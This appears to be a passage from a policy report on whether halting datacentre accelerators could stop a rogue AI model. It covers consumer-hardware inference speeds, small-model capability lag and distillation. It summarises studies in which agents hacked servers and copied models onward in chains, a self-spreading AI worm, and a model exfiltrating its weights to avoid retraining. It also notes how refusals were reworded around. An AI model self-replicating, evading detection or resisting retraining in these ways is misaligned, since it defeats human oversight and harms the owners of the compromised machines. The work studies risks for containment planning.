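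At 4 bits, the 27-billion model has 13.5 GB of active weights, because it is a dense model, one that uses every parameter for every token. DeepSeek-R1 has 18.5 GB. The ceilings for five machines are:

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | 27-billion model | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with two AMD EPYC 9355 processors | 1,150 GB | 1,228 GB/s | 91 tokens/s | 66 tokens/s |
| Apple desktop, M3 Ultra | 512 GB | 819 GB/s | 61 tokens/s | 44 tokens/s |
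| Gaming card, RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 133 tokens/s | does not fit |
| High-end Apple laptop, M4 Max | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | 40 tokens/s | does not fit |
| Basic Apple laptop, M2 | 16 GB | 102 GB/s | 8 tokens/s | barely a twentieth fits |

The M4 Max figures come from *Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon* (2026), and the rest come from Wang and colleagues and from Javat and Kazakov. If the 5-trillion-parameter model activated the same share of its parameters as R1, it would read 138 GB per token. A server with enough memory and the bandwidth of the AMD machine could then generate at most nine tokens a second.

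Some ordinary processors have much faster memory. *Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy* (2025) gives a memory bandwidth of about 500 GB/s for current AMD servers, but 7 TB/s for one type of machine on Microsoft's cloud, about twice that of an Nvidia H100. A halt order that listed only GPUs and TPUs would not cover that machine, even though it is in a datacentre. Puri also charts rising bandwidth in successive MacBooks and notes that US export controls restrict none of them.

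### Why mixture-of-experts models suit these machines

An ordinary server has much more memory than an accelerator, but the memory is slower. This suits a mixture-of-experts model, which needs a lot of memory but reads only a small part of it for each token. If R1 were dense, the AMD server would have to read 336 GB per token at 4 bits and could generate fewer than four tokens a second. Because R1 has only 37 billion active parameters, the maximum speed is 18 times higher.

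LMSYS's *Cost Effective Deployment of DeepSeek R1 with Intel® Xeon® 6 CPU* (2025) reports tests by Intel engineers on a server with two Xeon processors and no graphics card. At 8 bits, R1 took 68 milliseconds per token and a dense 70-billion-parameter model took 77, even though R1 is almost ten times larger.

A graphics card can share the work with the main processor. In a mixture-of-experts model, the card usually handles attention and the other parts that every token needs, while the experts stay in main memory for the processor to run. Even very old cards are useful. *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes running a 35-billion-parameter model on a PC with a graphics card from 2011. The card processes the prompt, and the main processor generates the answer.

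Speed depends heavily on how the software divides the work. Javat and Kazakov ran an 80-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 28% of it outside an RTX 5090's memory and got 4.7 tokens a second. When they used 2-bit quantization to fit the whole model on the card, they got 76. They attribute the difference to the slow link between the card and the rest of the machine. But the model has only 3 billion active parameters, so each token required reading about 0.4 GB from outside the card. Ordinary memory at 50 GB/s could supply that more than 100 times a second, which suggests that better software would have closed much of the gap.

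Other programs on a home computer can also slow a model down. *APTO* (Zhong, Wang and Chen, 2026) found that two existing systems took 2.6 and 3.6 times as long per token when another program was using the processor heavily. An agent's own tools can cause this slowdown. When Zhong and colleagues replayed recordings of coding agents at work, the tools pushed processor use from 2% to 96% in less than a second. To reduce the slowdown, they had the processor and the graphics card take experts from opposite ends of a queue, so that whichever was free did more. With this method, the model generated text on average 3.45 times as fast as with earlier systems when the processor was busy.

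### Measured writing speeds

Real machines fall short of the ceiling by varying amounts. In the table below, the ceiling is based only on main memory, and the 4-bit rows assume exactly four bits per weight.

| Machine | Model | Ceiling, tokens/s | Measured, tokens/s | Share of ceiling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two EPYC 9355, with gaming card | DeepSeek-R1, 8 bits | 33 | 21.5 | 65% | Wang and colleagues |
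| Two EPYC 9355, with gaming card | DeepSeek-R1, 4 bits | 66 | 28 | 42% | Wang and colleagues |
| Two Xeon 6980P, no graphics card | DeepSeek-R1, 8 bits | 46 | 14.7 | 32% | LMSYS |
| Apple M3 Ultra | Llama 3.3, 70 billion, dense, 4 bits | 23 | 13.1 | 56% | Javat and Kazakov |
| Apple M4 Pro | Llama 3.3, 70 billion, dense, 4 bits | 8 | 5.1 | 65% | Javat and Kazakov |
| Apple M3 Ultra | Qwen3-Next, 80 billion, 3 billion active, 4 bits | 546 | 49.1 | 9% | Javat and Kazakov |
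| Apple M4 Pro | Qwen3-Next, 80 billion, 3 billion active, 4 bits | 182 | 52.3 | 29% | Javat and Kazakov |

Large models and dense ones can reasonably be expected to reach a third to two-thirds of the ceiling. The formula greatly overestimates the speed of the model with 3 billion active parameters, because reading its weights takes so little time that other delays account for most of the total. The M3 Ultra was slightly slower than the M4 Pro despite having three times the bandwidth. Javat and Kazakov suspect that the link between its two chips slows it down.

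Accelerators also leave some of their memory bandwidth unused. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion parameters generating text for one user. Nvidia's L4 used 81% of its memory bandwidth, while the much faster H100 used only 27%, mainly because starting each small step of the calculation takes time. Moving a single copy of a model from an accelerator to an ordinary processor therefore slows it less than one would expect from the difference in bandwidth.

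Quantization also speeds up writing less than the formula predicts. Going from 8 bits to 4 should double the speed, but *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) found gains of 64% on an M2 Pro laptop chip and only 20% on an M3 Ultra for a model with about a billion active parameters.

Long texts slow the machine further, because it also has to read its record of the text so far. Wang and colleagues' server, running a 4-bit version of R1, wrote 28 tokens a second with a short text and 19 with a text of 128,000 tokens.

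Much of the speed comes from software. On the Xeon server, the popular program llama.cpp took 172 milliseconds per token to run R1, two and a half times as long as Intel's code on the same chips. *HiNa-MoE* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing programs used about 20% less of the available bandwidth when they spread a model over two processors, because each processor kept fetching weights from the other's memory. The team's own software made inference up to about twice as fast. New software can therefore make an ordinary server run a model faster years after its owner bought it.

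These machines are weaker still at running many agents at once. In the AMD accelerator tests of V4-Flash, total output rose about 15-fold as the number of simultaneous requests went from one to 64. On Wang and colleagues' server, going from one request to six raised total output by only 61%, leaving each request with fewer than six tokens a second. Different requests need different experts, so the processor must read more weights at every step, and it has little spare bandwidth. One such server can run a single agent at a reasonable pace, but it is a poor substitute for an accelerator server running 64 agents.

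### Reading a long prompt

Ordinary processors are weakest at reading the prompt. They process many of its tokens together, so the limit on speed shifts from memory bandwidth to arithmetic. Wang and colleagues put this shift at about 512 tokens on the kind of system they studied.

With 37 billion active parameters, each token takes 74 billion FLOP. A prompt of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, takes 7.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP before the cost of attention. The minimum reading time depends on how much arithmetic the machine can sustain:

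- At 5 trillion FLOP per second, roughly what a server processor manages with its general-purpose instructions, it is about 25 minutes.
- At 40 trillion, it is about three minutes.
- At 400 trillion, on a fast accelerator, it is under 20 seconds.

The first two speeds are realistic for processors on sale. Recent Intel server chips have matrix units, which are circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. *DualPace* (2026) cites measurements of 20 and 40 trillion FLOP per second for two generations of these chips, up to 4.5 and 9 times their speed without the matrix units. That implies a speed of about 4.4 trillion without them. For the earlier generation, *CoX-MoE* (2026) gives theoretical peaks of 18 trillion without matrix units and 144 trillion with them, so real programs reach only a fraction of the theoretical peak.

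Measurements of R1 match these estimates well. On the Xeon server, Intel's software used the matrix units to read a 1,024-token prompt in 1.9 seconds, or about 540 tokens a second. At 74 billion FLOP per token, that is 40 trillion FLOP per second. With llama.cpp, the same prompt took 24.5 seconds, or about 3 trillion FLOP per second. At those rates, a 100,000-token prompt would take three minutes with Intel's software and 40 minutes with llama.cpp. Attention would add to both times.

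For comparison, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's own service processes about 4,000 new input tokens per second per Nvidia H800, with 32 chips working together. At that rate, each chip performs about 300 trillion FLOP per second, and 100,000 tokens take 25 seconds of one chip's time.

A gaming card removes much of the obstacle, even though the model doesn't fit in its memory. Wang and colleagues send the weights through the card one part at a time, loading the next part while the card applies the current one to the whole prompt. Sending all 671 GB takes at least ten seconds over a typical 64 GB/s link, which is too slow to be worthwhile for a short question. For a long prompt, the same transfer serves thousands of tokens. The system read up to 1,200 tokens a second with one RTX 5090 and 1,800 with two. With one card, it read 32,000 tokens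 within 30 seconds. If it could sustain those speeds, it would read 100,000 tokens in 83 seconds with one card and 56 with two.

Agents can also keep a record of the text the model has already processed, so that it has to read only new text at each step. Suppose an agent based on R1 reads 2,000 new tokens at each step, such as a web page or an error log, and writes 300. On a server that manages 5 trillion FLOP per second and writes 15 tokens a second, reading would take 30 seconds and writing 20, so the agent could take about 1,700 steps a day. If it lost the record, for example in a crash, rereading a long text could add 25 minutes.

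Models with fewer active parameters need proportionally less computation to read a prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 13 billion, could read 100,000 tokens in just under nine minutes at 5 trillion FLOP per second, again not counting attention. Its weights take 142 GB at 4 bits, which is slightly too much for the largest M4 Max laptop but fits easily in the memory of a 512 GB desktop.

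## How capable the models are that fit on ordinary hardware

A model running on hardware that an accelerator halt does not affect is dangerous only if it is capable enough to do harm there. The largest commercial models do not fit on a home computer, and the models that do fit are weaker. Researchers often express this difference as a lag, which is how long ago a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, first scored as high on a test as the small model does.

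### The lag on standard tests

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card, the RTX 5090, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. One of them, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Alibaba released in July 2025, scored 53 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024 and its o3-mini 55 in January 2025, so the lag on this index was six to eight months. Frontier models had improved a lot in that time, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a week after the Qwen model, scored 69.

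The lag was similar or slightly longer in February 2026, when Alibaba released a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model that takes up 17.5 GB at 4 bits. It scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.6 in March 2025 and OpenAI's o3 147.1 in April, so the lag was ten or eleven months. This estimate is rough, because the Qwen model's confidence interval runs from 141 to 151 and includes the scores of both o1 and GPT-5. The rate of progress gives a similar estimate. Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and the best Google model at the time scored 12 points more than Qwen, which is about ten months of progress at that rate.

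By August 2026, a model that could run on one gaming card scored almost as high as much larger open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that this 27-billion-parameter model was one point behind GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters), from the Chinese company Z.ai, and a new version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.7 trillion). The index had become harder since 2025, so this 52 is a much better result than o1's. An even smaller model may now be better than Qwen 3.8 27B. Ganglani (2026), in *Inkling-2-Mini Local AI Model Benchmark*, examines a claim that a 5.4 GB model, which would fit in the memory of a basic laptop, beats it at coding and reasoning.

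The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a lag of 93 days on 3 December, using another Artificial Analysis index. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the leading proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures compare only released models, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

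### Agent, coding and security tests

Standard test scores probably make small models look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers can train a model on published test questions or very similar ones, and Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be optimised for specific tests.

*How far behind are open models* measured how far open-weight models of all sizes lag behind closed ones on tests with public and private questions. It divides the scores on 17 tests into steps, usually of 5%, and counts the months between the first closed model to reach each step and the first open one. The recent gap was 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Some of the difference may come from the way testers run the models. To keep private questions secret, they often use outside hosting companies, whose software can make an open model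 perform slightly worse. The analysis nevertheless suggests, though only as speculation, that the gap is even larger on real work.

Tests of agents also suggest a longer lag. A reader commenting on the analysis cites results from the evaluation organisation METR, which measures how long a task an agent can complete. On that measure, Moonshot's Kimi K2, from November 2025, was about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier. Kimi K2 is far too large for a gaming card, so a model that fits on one would probably have been further behind.

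Another reader, who writes code with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B, likes the small model for dull work, partly because it has to be watched closely. But the reader considers frontier models clearly better at coding without human review, and a rogue model would always have to work without review.

The Artificial Analysis index includes agent and coding tests, such as Terminal-Bench, in which a model uses a computer's command line. Qwen 3.8 27B's good score on the index therefore reflects some practical ability. But it took 28.8 minutes per task, compared with a median of 15.6 for similar models, so it was slow even without running on weaker hardware.

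In a hacking test from May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other computers and copied itself there in 81% of attempts, and Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is much stronger overall but also succeeded in 33%, so a higher general score does not guarantee better hacking ability.

Small models have particular trouble completing a long series of steps. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps of copying themselves to new devices, but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. GLM-5.2 could complete the whole process in a simplified test.

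A small difference in reliability can produce a large difference in results on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the task without a mistake 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it does so only 36% of the time. Real agents do better than this because many mistakes can be corrected, but a model that is nearly as good as another at separate questions can still be much worse at a long task.

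### Running today's largest models outside a datacentre

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some frontier models are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters, and that models this large have to run in datacentres. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos cannot feasibly copy itself at present, because of the resources it needs.

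Such a model would not fit on a single home computer. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it would need at least five of Apple's largest desktops linked together. But an ordinary server with 3 TB of memory could run it slowly without any accelerator.

Somebody would first have to get the weights onto such a server. If the weights of today's largest model are still in situation A, on accelerators and storage that its developer controls, a halt can stop every copy. The model's size then makes it easier to contain, because a multi-terabyte transfer is slow and easy to notice, and few places could run the model afterwards.

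Anyone with enough memory can already run large open-weight models. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes how Axel Labs ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 748 billion parameters, on a PC with one older gaming card and a large amount of ordinary memory. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so it takes up 550 GB at 4 bits and would fit on the AMD server described earlier. With 55 billion of those parameters active, memory bandwidth would limit it to about 45 tokens a second there, and a realistic speed is a third to two-thirds of that, or 15 to 30 tokens a second. Stopping every accelerator in the world could therefore still leave a model about six months behind the frontier running at that speed.

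### Distillation

Distillation, or training a small model (the student) on the outputs of a large one (the teacher), can also bring a large model's abilities to small machines. The developer collects the teacher's answers to many prompts, often with its written reasoning, then trains the student to predict these answers one token at a time.

If the developer can see the probability that the teacher gives to each possible next token, the student can learn from all of those probabilities. A common measure of its error on one token is:

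loss = −Σ p × ln q

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. If the teacher gives three words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%, the loss is 0.99. It falls to its minimum of 0.80 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A developer who has only the teacher's text treats each word the teacher wrote as having a probability of 100%.

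Distillation can greatly improve a small model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a version of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that it had trained on the outputs of its own 671-billion-parameter R1. According to Epoch AI's data, the distilled version scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 47% for Alibaba's version.

Distillation requires only the teacher model's outputs, so student models could run on home computers even if the teacher's weights stayed in the developer's datacentre, where a halt can reach them.

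Distillation takes little computation when the student starts as a finished open-weight model. By the 6ND formula, training a 27-billion-parameter student on a billion tokens from the teacher takes 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about five days on one accelerator that sustains 400 trillion FLOP per second. The four-accelerator server that ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash could generate those tokens in about nine days. An ordinary server running R1 at 28 tokens a second would need more than a year. A halt would therefore make it much harder to start distilling a model, but it would not affect students that were already trained.

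### Whether a distilled successor is the same model

A quantized copy is the original model with its parameters rounded, whereas a distilled student is a different model with its own parameters, usually far fewer. Most of what the student can do comes from its own earlier training. Distillation trains it to imitate the teacher on the text it is given, and it may behave differently on other text.

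A student model may therefore lack some of its teacher's abilities. If it is trained on solutions to mathematics problems, for example, it may learn little of the teacher's skill at finding flaws in software. It also has fewer parameters in which to store facts, so it is likely to know less than the teacher even if it learns to reason in a similar way.

The teacher's aims may not carry over either. Suppose a model behaves dangerously only when it has a chance to escape, and a developer distils it by training a student on its answers to ordinary programming questions. Those answers don't directly train the student to escape. The student could still acquire the teacher's aims if the text expressed them, or if the teacher was able to choose text that would pass them on. A benchmark score can't show whether this has happened, because two models with the same score can behave very differently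 when unobserved.

Training does not reliably give a model the aims that its trainer intends. A rogue model that tried to create a small successor with its own aims would therefore face a problem that its developers had failed to solve. It might do better to copy its own weights, if it could find machines large enough to run them.

Halting every copy of the teacher would stop that model, even if its students were still running. The students might be harmless, or dangerous in their own ways, and investigators would have to find and test them to know.

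### The case that controls on large compute miss small models

Puri's January 2026 position paper argues that controls on large amounts of computing leave serious gaps, because models under 30 billion parameters can already support harmful activity. Its evidence is about people misusing models, so it applies only partly to a model acting on its own.

Puri first looked at test results for more than 5,000 open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. The model size needed to average 35% across six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. That score is modest, since the best model averaged 52%. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have trained some models to do well on these tests.

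Puri broke past disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns into pieces of text, sound and images, and measured the computation needed to generate each piece on an Nvidia V100, an old datacentre chip. Simulations then varied uncertain quantities, such as the length of a post or the size of the model. One V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra could supply most of the likely range of computation for each campaign. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign.

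In one campaign, a network of automated accounts posted about Brexit some 50,000 to 100,000 times. If each post were 50 tokens long, a home computer writing 50 tokens a second could produce 100,000 posts in about 28 hours, so disabling every datacentre accelerator would not prevent a campaign of this size.

Regulators also could not close the gap just by lowering their compute thresholds. Puri found that ordinary work such as predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and training recommendation systems took more computation than any of the campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much legitimate research and business.

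Puri accepts that limits on compute stop large-scale threats such as drone swarms and mass surveillance, but argues that the Brexit campaign was small and may still have affected a major political event. Designing a deadly pathogen might also need very little computing. The pathogen example is less convincing for small models, because the design may still need more skill than those models have.

Puri concedes that researchers have not fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters can carry out these campaigns. The evidence is strongest for persuasion. In one experiment Puri cites, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive on political topics than a human control group and about as persuasive as many larger models. Security researchers writing on CleverHans also thought people had dismissed small free models too easily, and built an AI-driven computer worm to test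 this.

Puri's position paper shows that a halt would miss many harmful uses of AI, but it does not show that the models still running could yet manage without people. A criminal can choose the target, check the output and deal with whatever goes wrong, so the model only has to write convincing text or imitate a voice. A rogue model on a gaming PC would have to plan for itself, keep its machine running, find money or more machines, and avoid discovery for weeks. Small models are furthest behind on long tasks of this kind.

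### What a moving lag implies

The models that home computers can run keep getting better. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given level on tests falls by a factor of about five to ten each year, because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. Someone who already owns a computer benefits only from the better algorithms, but can do so just by downloading a newer model.

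Ahmad Osman predicted in a talk that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, and called the estimate conservative (AI Engineer, 2026). Qwen 3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026, more than a year before Osman's date. Zhou and Freeman expected that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they would catch up with GLM-5.2 on the self-copying test by the end of 2026.

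If the lag for a single gaming card stays at about ten months, home computers will run models as good as the best ones of December 2026 by about October 2027. If the true lag on difficult work is twice as long, the date becomes August 2028. Both dates assume that developers keep training better small models and releasing the weights. They do this training mostly on accelerators, so a long halt in accelerator use would slow it.

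Within a year or two, home hardware may be able to run models as capable as those that only a datacentre can run today. These would normally be new models from other developers. Even if a halt fully contained today's largest model, the authorities could later face models of similar ability on home computers.

This is a problem for plans that take years to carry out. The chips with built-in off-switches described earlier would take an estimated five and a half to eight years to come into wide use, so mid-2032 at the earliest. Even if home computers lag two years behind the frontier, by then they would be running models as capable as the frontier models of mid-2030, and the off-switches would not affect those computers.

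## Whether models can spread to scattered machines and run there

A model too large for any one machine it can reach can still run if it is split across several. To keep running this way after a halt, a rogue model would need enough machines, a tolerable speed across them, and a way to get onto them. Three studies from 2026 tested parts of this.

### Splitting one model across machines

The simplest way to split a model across machines is to give each one a group of consecutive layers. To produce a token, the first machine applies its layers and sends the result, a list of a few thousand numbers, to the second. The second applies its own layers and passes its result on. The last machine picks the token and sends it back to the first. The first machine can't start on the next token until this one arrives, because each token depends on the ones before it.

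With k machines, the machines therefore work one after another, and the times add up:

time per token = (w₁ + d₁) + (w₂ + d₂) + … + (wₖ + dₖ)

Here w is the time a machine spends on its layers, and d is the time its result takes to reach the next machine. Splitting the model over more machines of the same kind doesn't reduce the total work, because the machines still have to read every active weight from memory once per token, and each extra machine adds a delay. The model is split because no single machine has enough memory to hold it.

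Suppose eight desktop computers each need 5 milliseconds to do their share of the work on a token. In one building, with a delay of 1 millisecond between computers, a token takes 48 milliseconds, or about 21 tokens a second. If the same computers are in different cities, 50 milliseconds apart, a token takes 440 milliseconds and the speed falls to 2.3 tokens a second. Faster internet connections would hardly help, because the list of numbers each computer sends to the next is only about 10 kilobytes, so most of the delay is travel time.

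Datacentres often also divide each layer among several accelerators. This is faster because the chips work on the same token simultaneously, but they have to exchange partial results about twice per layer. For a model with 60 layers and a delay of 50 milliseconds between machines, those exchanges alone would take six seconds per token. A model spread across scattered machines would therefore run faster if each machine held whole layers.

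Zhou and Freeman, at Anthropic, connected 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 across them. At 4 bits per parameter, a model this size takes up 13 GB. Each box had 4 GB of memory, so none could hold the model alone, but a fifteenth of it is less than 1 GB.

The boxes generated 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, 10,000 tokens take about seven hours, and a task that needs 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes a day and a half. This is too slow for customers, but a program that nobody is waiting for might still get something done if its task doesn't depend on quick replies.

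Putting each box in a different home would make little difference because the boxes are already very slow. Each box accounts for about 170 milliseconds of the time per token, so an extra delay of 50 milliseconds per box would slow the group only from 0.39 to 0.30 tokens a second. Long distances would be a serious handicap for fast machines.

A group can also work on several texts at once. While the second box works on one text, the first can start on another, and with 15 texts in progress every box could be busy all the time. In principle, that would raise the total to almost six tokens a second. Each text would still advance at 0.39 tokens a second or less, and the boxes would need memory for all 15 texts.

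Reliability is harder to fix. If one box goes offline, the whole copy stops until another machine takes over its layers. If each box is available 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available together 86% of the time. At 95% each, that falls to 46%. 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the experiment, lists replacing lost machines among the jobs such a network's software has to do. Spare boxes holding duplicate layers would help, but each copy of the model would then need more boxes.

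A much smaller model avoids these problems by fitting on one device. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a small home computer with 4 GB of memory, where it wrote about 13 tokens a second. It passed six of eight simple checks. It also tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist and wasn't on the list of three devices it was allowed to control. The 4-billion-parameter version would not fit alongside the computer's normal work. A model like this is far from being able to break into other machines.

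Disabling AI accelerators would not have affected the TV boxes or Saxton's computer, but in both cases a person had installed the model.

### Installing a copy on somebody else's server

Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether an AI agent could install a model on another machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues gave an agent a target server running a web application with a flaw they had planted. They prompted the agent to break in and set up a complete working copy of a model, along with the program that lets the model act as an agent. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered a request.

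In most of the runs, the attacker and the target were two isolated software environments on the same physical machine. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments in all. These are the results for the first target:

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refused | Working copies, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 124 | 62% | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 26 | 4% | 0 of 25 |
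| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 0% | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 19% | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0% | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 14% | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 10% | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 6% | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 33% | 0 of 85 |
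| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 56% | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The researchers had the Claude and GPT models install Qwen3.5-122B rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights were on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers, where the agents could not reach them. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can install another company's model. To copy itself, it would first have to obtain its own weights and then find much larger machines.

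Leaving out refusals also inflates some models' success rates. GPT-5.4 made a working copy in only 15% of all its runs, including refusals, compared with 27% for Qwen3.6-27B. But refusals are a weak barrier in an open-weight model. The Qwen models refused inconsistently, rewording the task could get around their refusals, and anyone with the weights can retrain a model not to refuse.

The samples are small. For 16 successes in 48 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 47%, so the 27-billion-parameter model may have done better than the 122-billion one only by chance. The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 in nine months is too large to be chance. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

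Breaking in was often easier than getting a copy to run. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 of the runs it didn't refuse, but got a copy working in only six. Qwen3.5-122B gained control in 30 of 47 runs and got a copy working in nine. When open-weight models failed late in the process, it was usually because a transfer timed out or the agent filled its context window. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pan and others in which a 32-billion-parameter model that started with direct access to the target copied itself in 70% of attempts.

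The targets were much easier than most real servers. Each had one simple flaw and lacked a web application firewall, a limit on repeated attempts and intrusion detection. Each also stored its login details in a place where real applications rarely keep them. The prompt named the target, so the agent never had to search the internet for one. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to this kind of spread outside a laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable GPUs.

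The agents were also following instructions, so the success rates measure whether they can spread, not whether they would try without being told to. The evidence on that second question is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests by the end of 2025, even though its measure of the ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Air and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, but only after researchers trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. A person who wanted to release a self-copying model could tell it to spread, as Palisade did.

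The researchers let replicas of Qwen3.5-122B attack new targets with different flaws to see whether a copy could make further copies. The success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. In a later test on separate rented machines, they started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada with a single prompt. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment.

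If each step succeeded 33% of the time, as the model did on the first target, three in a row would succeed about one time in 27. Retries would raise those odds, and defended servers would lower them. The chain shows that such a sequence is possible, but it is too little evidence to estimate the success rate.

Copying a model also leaves traces. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 119 GB, which takes 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second and 13 hours at 20 megabits per second, a plausible home upload speed. Air and colleagues count such transfers among the signs defenders could look for, along with network scanning and unusual GPU use. They doubt that defenders would notice in time, because companies that work with AI routinely move large models and the agents used several transfer methods. Some agents realised that the model was public and downloaded it from Hugging Face instead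 of copying it from the attacking machine, though no one had suggested this. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite.

Halting all datacentre accelerators would have stopped every one of these replicas, because they all ran on Nvidia A100 or H100 chips. Stopping the four-machine chain would have taken some cooperation, though, because the machines belonged to three cloud companies and an order covering only US datacentres would have shut down just one of the four.

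Air and colleagues argue that the result is already possible on consumer hardware, since models the size of Qwen3.6-27B can run on a top gaming card. They didn't test this, as all their copies of that model ran on datacentre GPUs with 80 GB of memory. A card with 32 GB would need a quantized version, which may be worse at long tasks. The agent would also have to find gaming PCs it could break into, and home routers normally block uninvited connections from the internet.

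### A worm that borrows accelerators

Most machines on an office network have no accelerator, but a model can use them without running on them. A team led from the University of Toronto built a computer worm that works this way, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. This one puts a small agent program on every machine it infects, and also puts the model on those with a suitable GPU. The agents on the other machines send their text to one of the GPU machines and act on the answer. If that machine goes down, the software redirects their requests to another GPU machine.

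The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Five of the machines counted as GPU machines. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. In 15 runs of seven days each, it gained control of 23.1 machines on average and installed a running copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies had seven generations. The worm could change its own code and sometimes did, so the researchers checked the machines directly instead of relying on its logs.

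Individual attacks gained control of the target in 44% of attempts. Most failures came from faulty code, after the model had found the right weakness and chosen a sensible approach. The worm made up for this by trying again from other machines, where a different agent might take a different route.

Earlier worms such as WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, carried a fixed set of attacks, so software updates that fixed the flaws they exploited stopped them. The Toronto worm generated an attack for each target. When the researchers gave it public documents about three flaws disclosed after its model's training, it gained full control of the affected machines in 41 of 67 attempts.

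People had done part of the worm's work in advance. At first the agents consistently made mistakes when installing its software on unfamiliar machines, much as Palisade's agents had. Guan and colleagues therefore wrote special installation tools, and with them the worm installed itself on 88% of the machines it controlled. They also built a memory system and a library of guidance for the model. They consider this surrounding software the main reason for the worm's success, so a rogue model with only its own weights and a command line would start in a weaker position.

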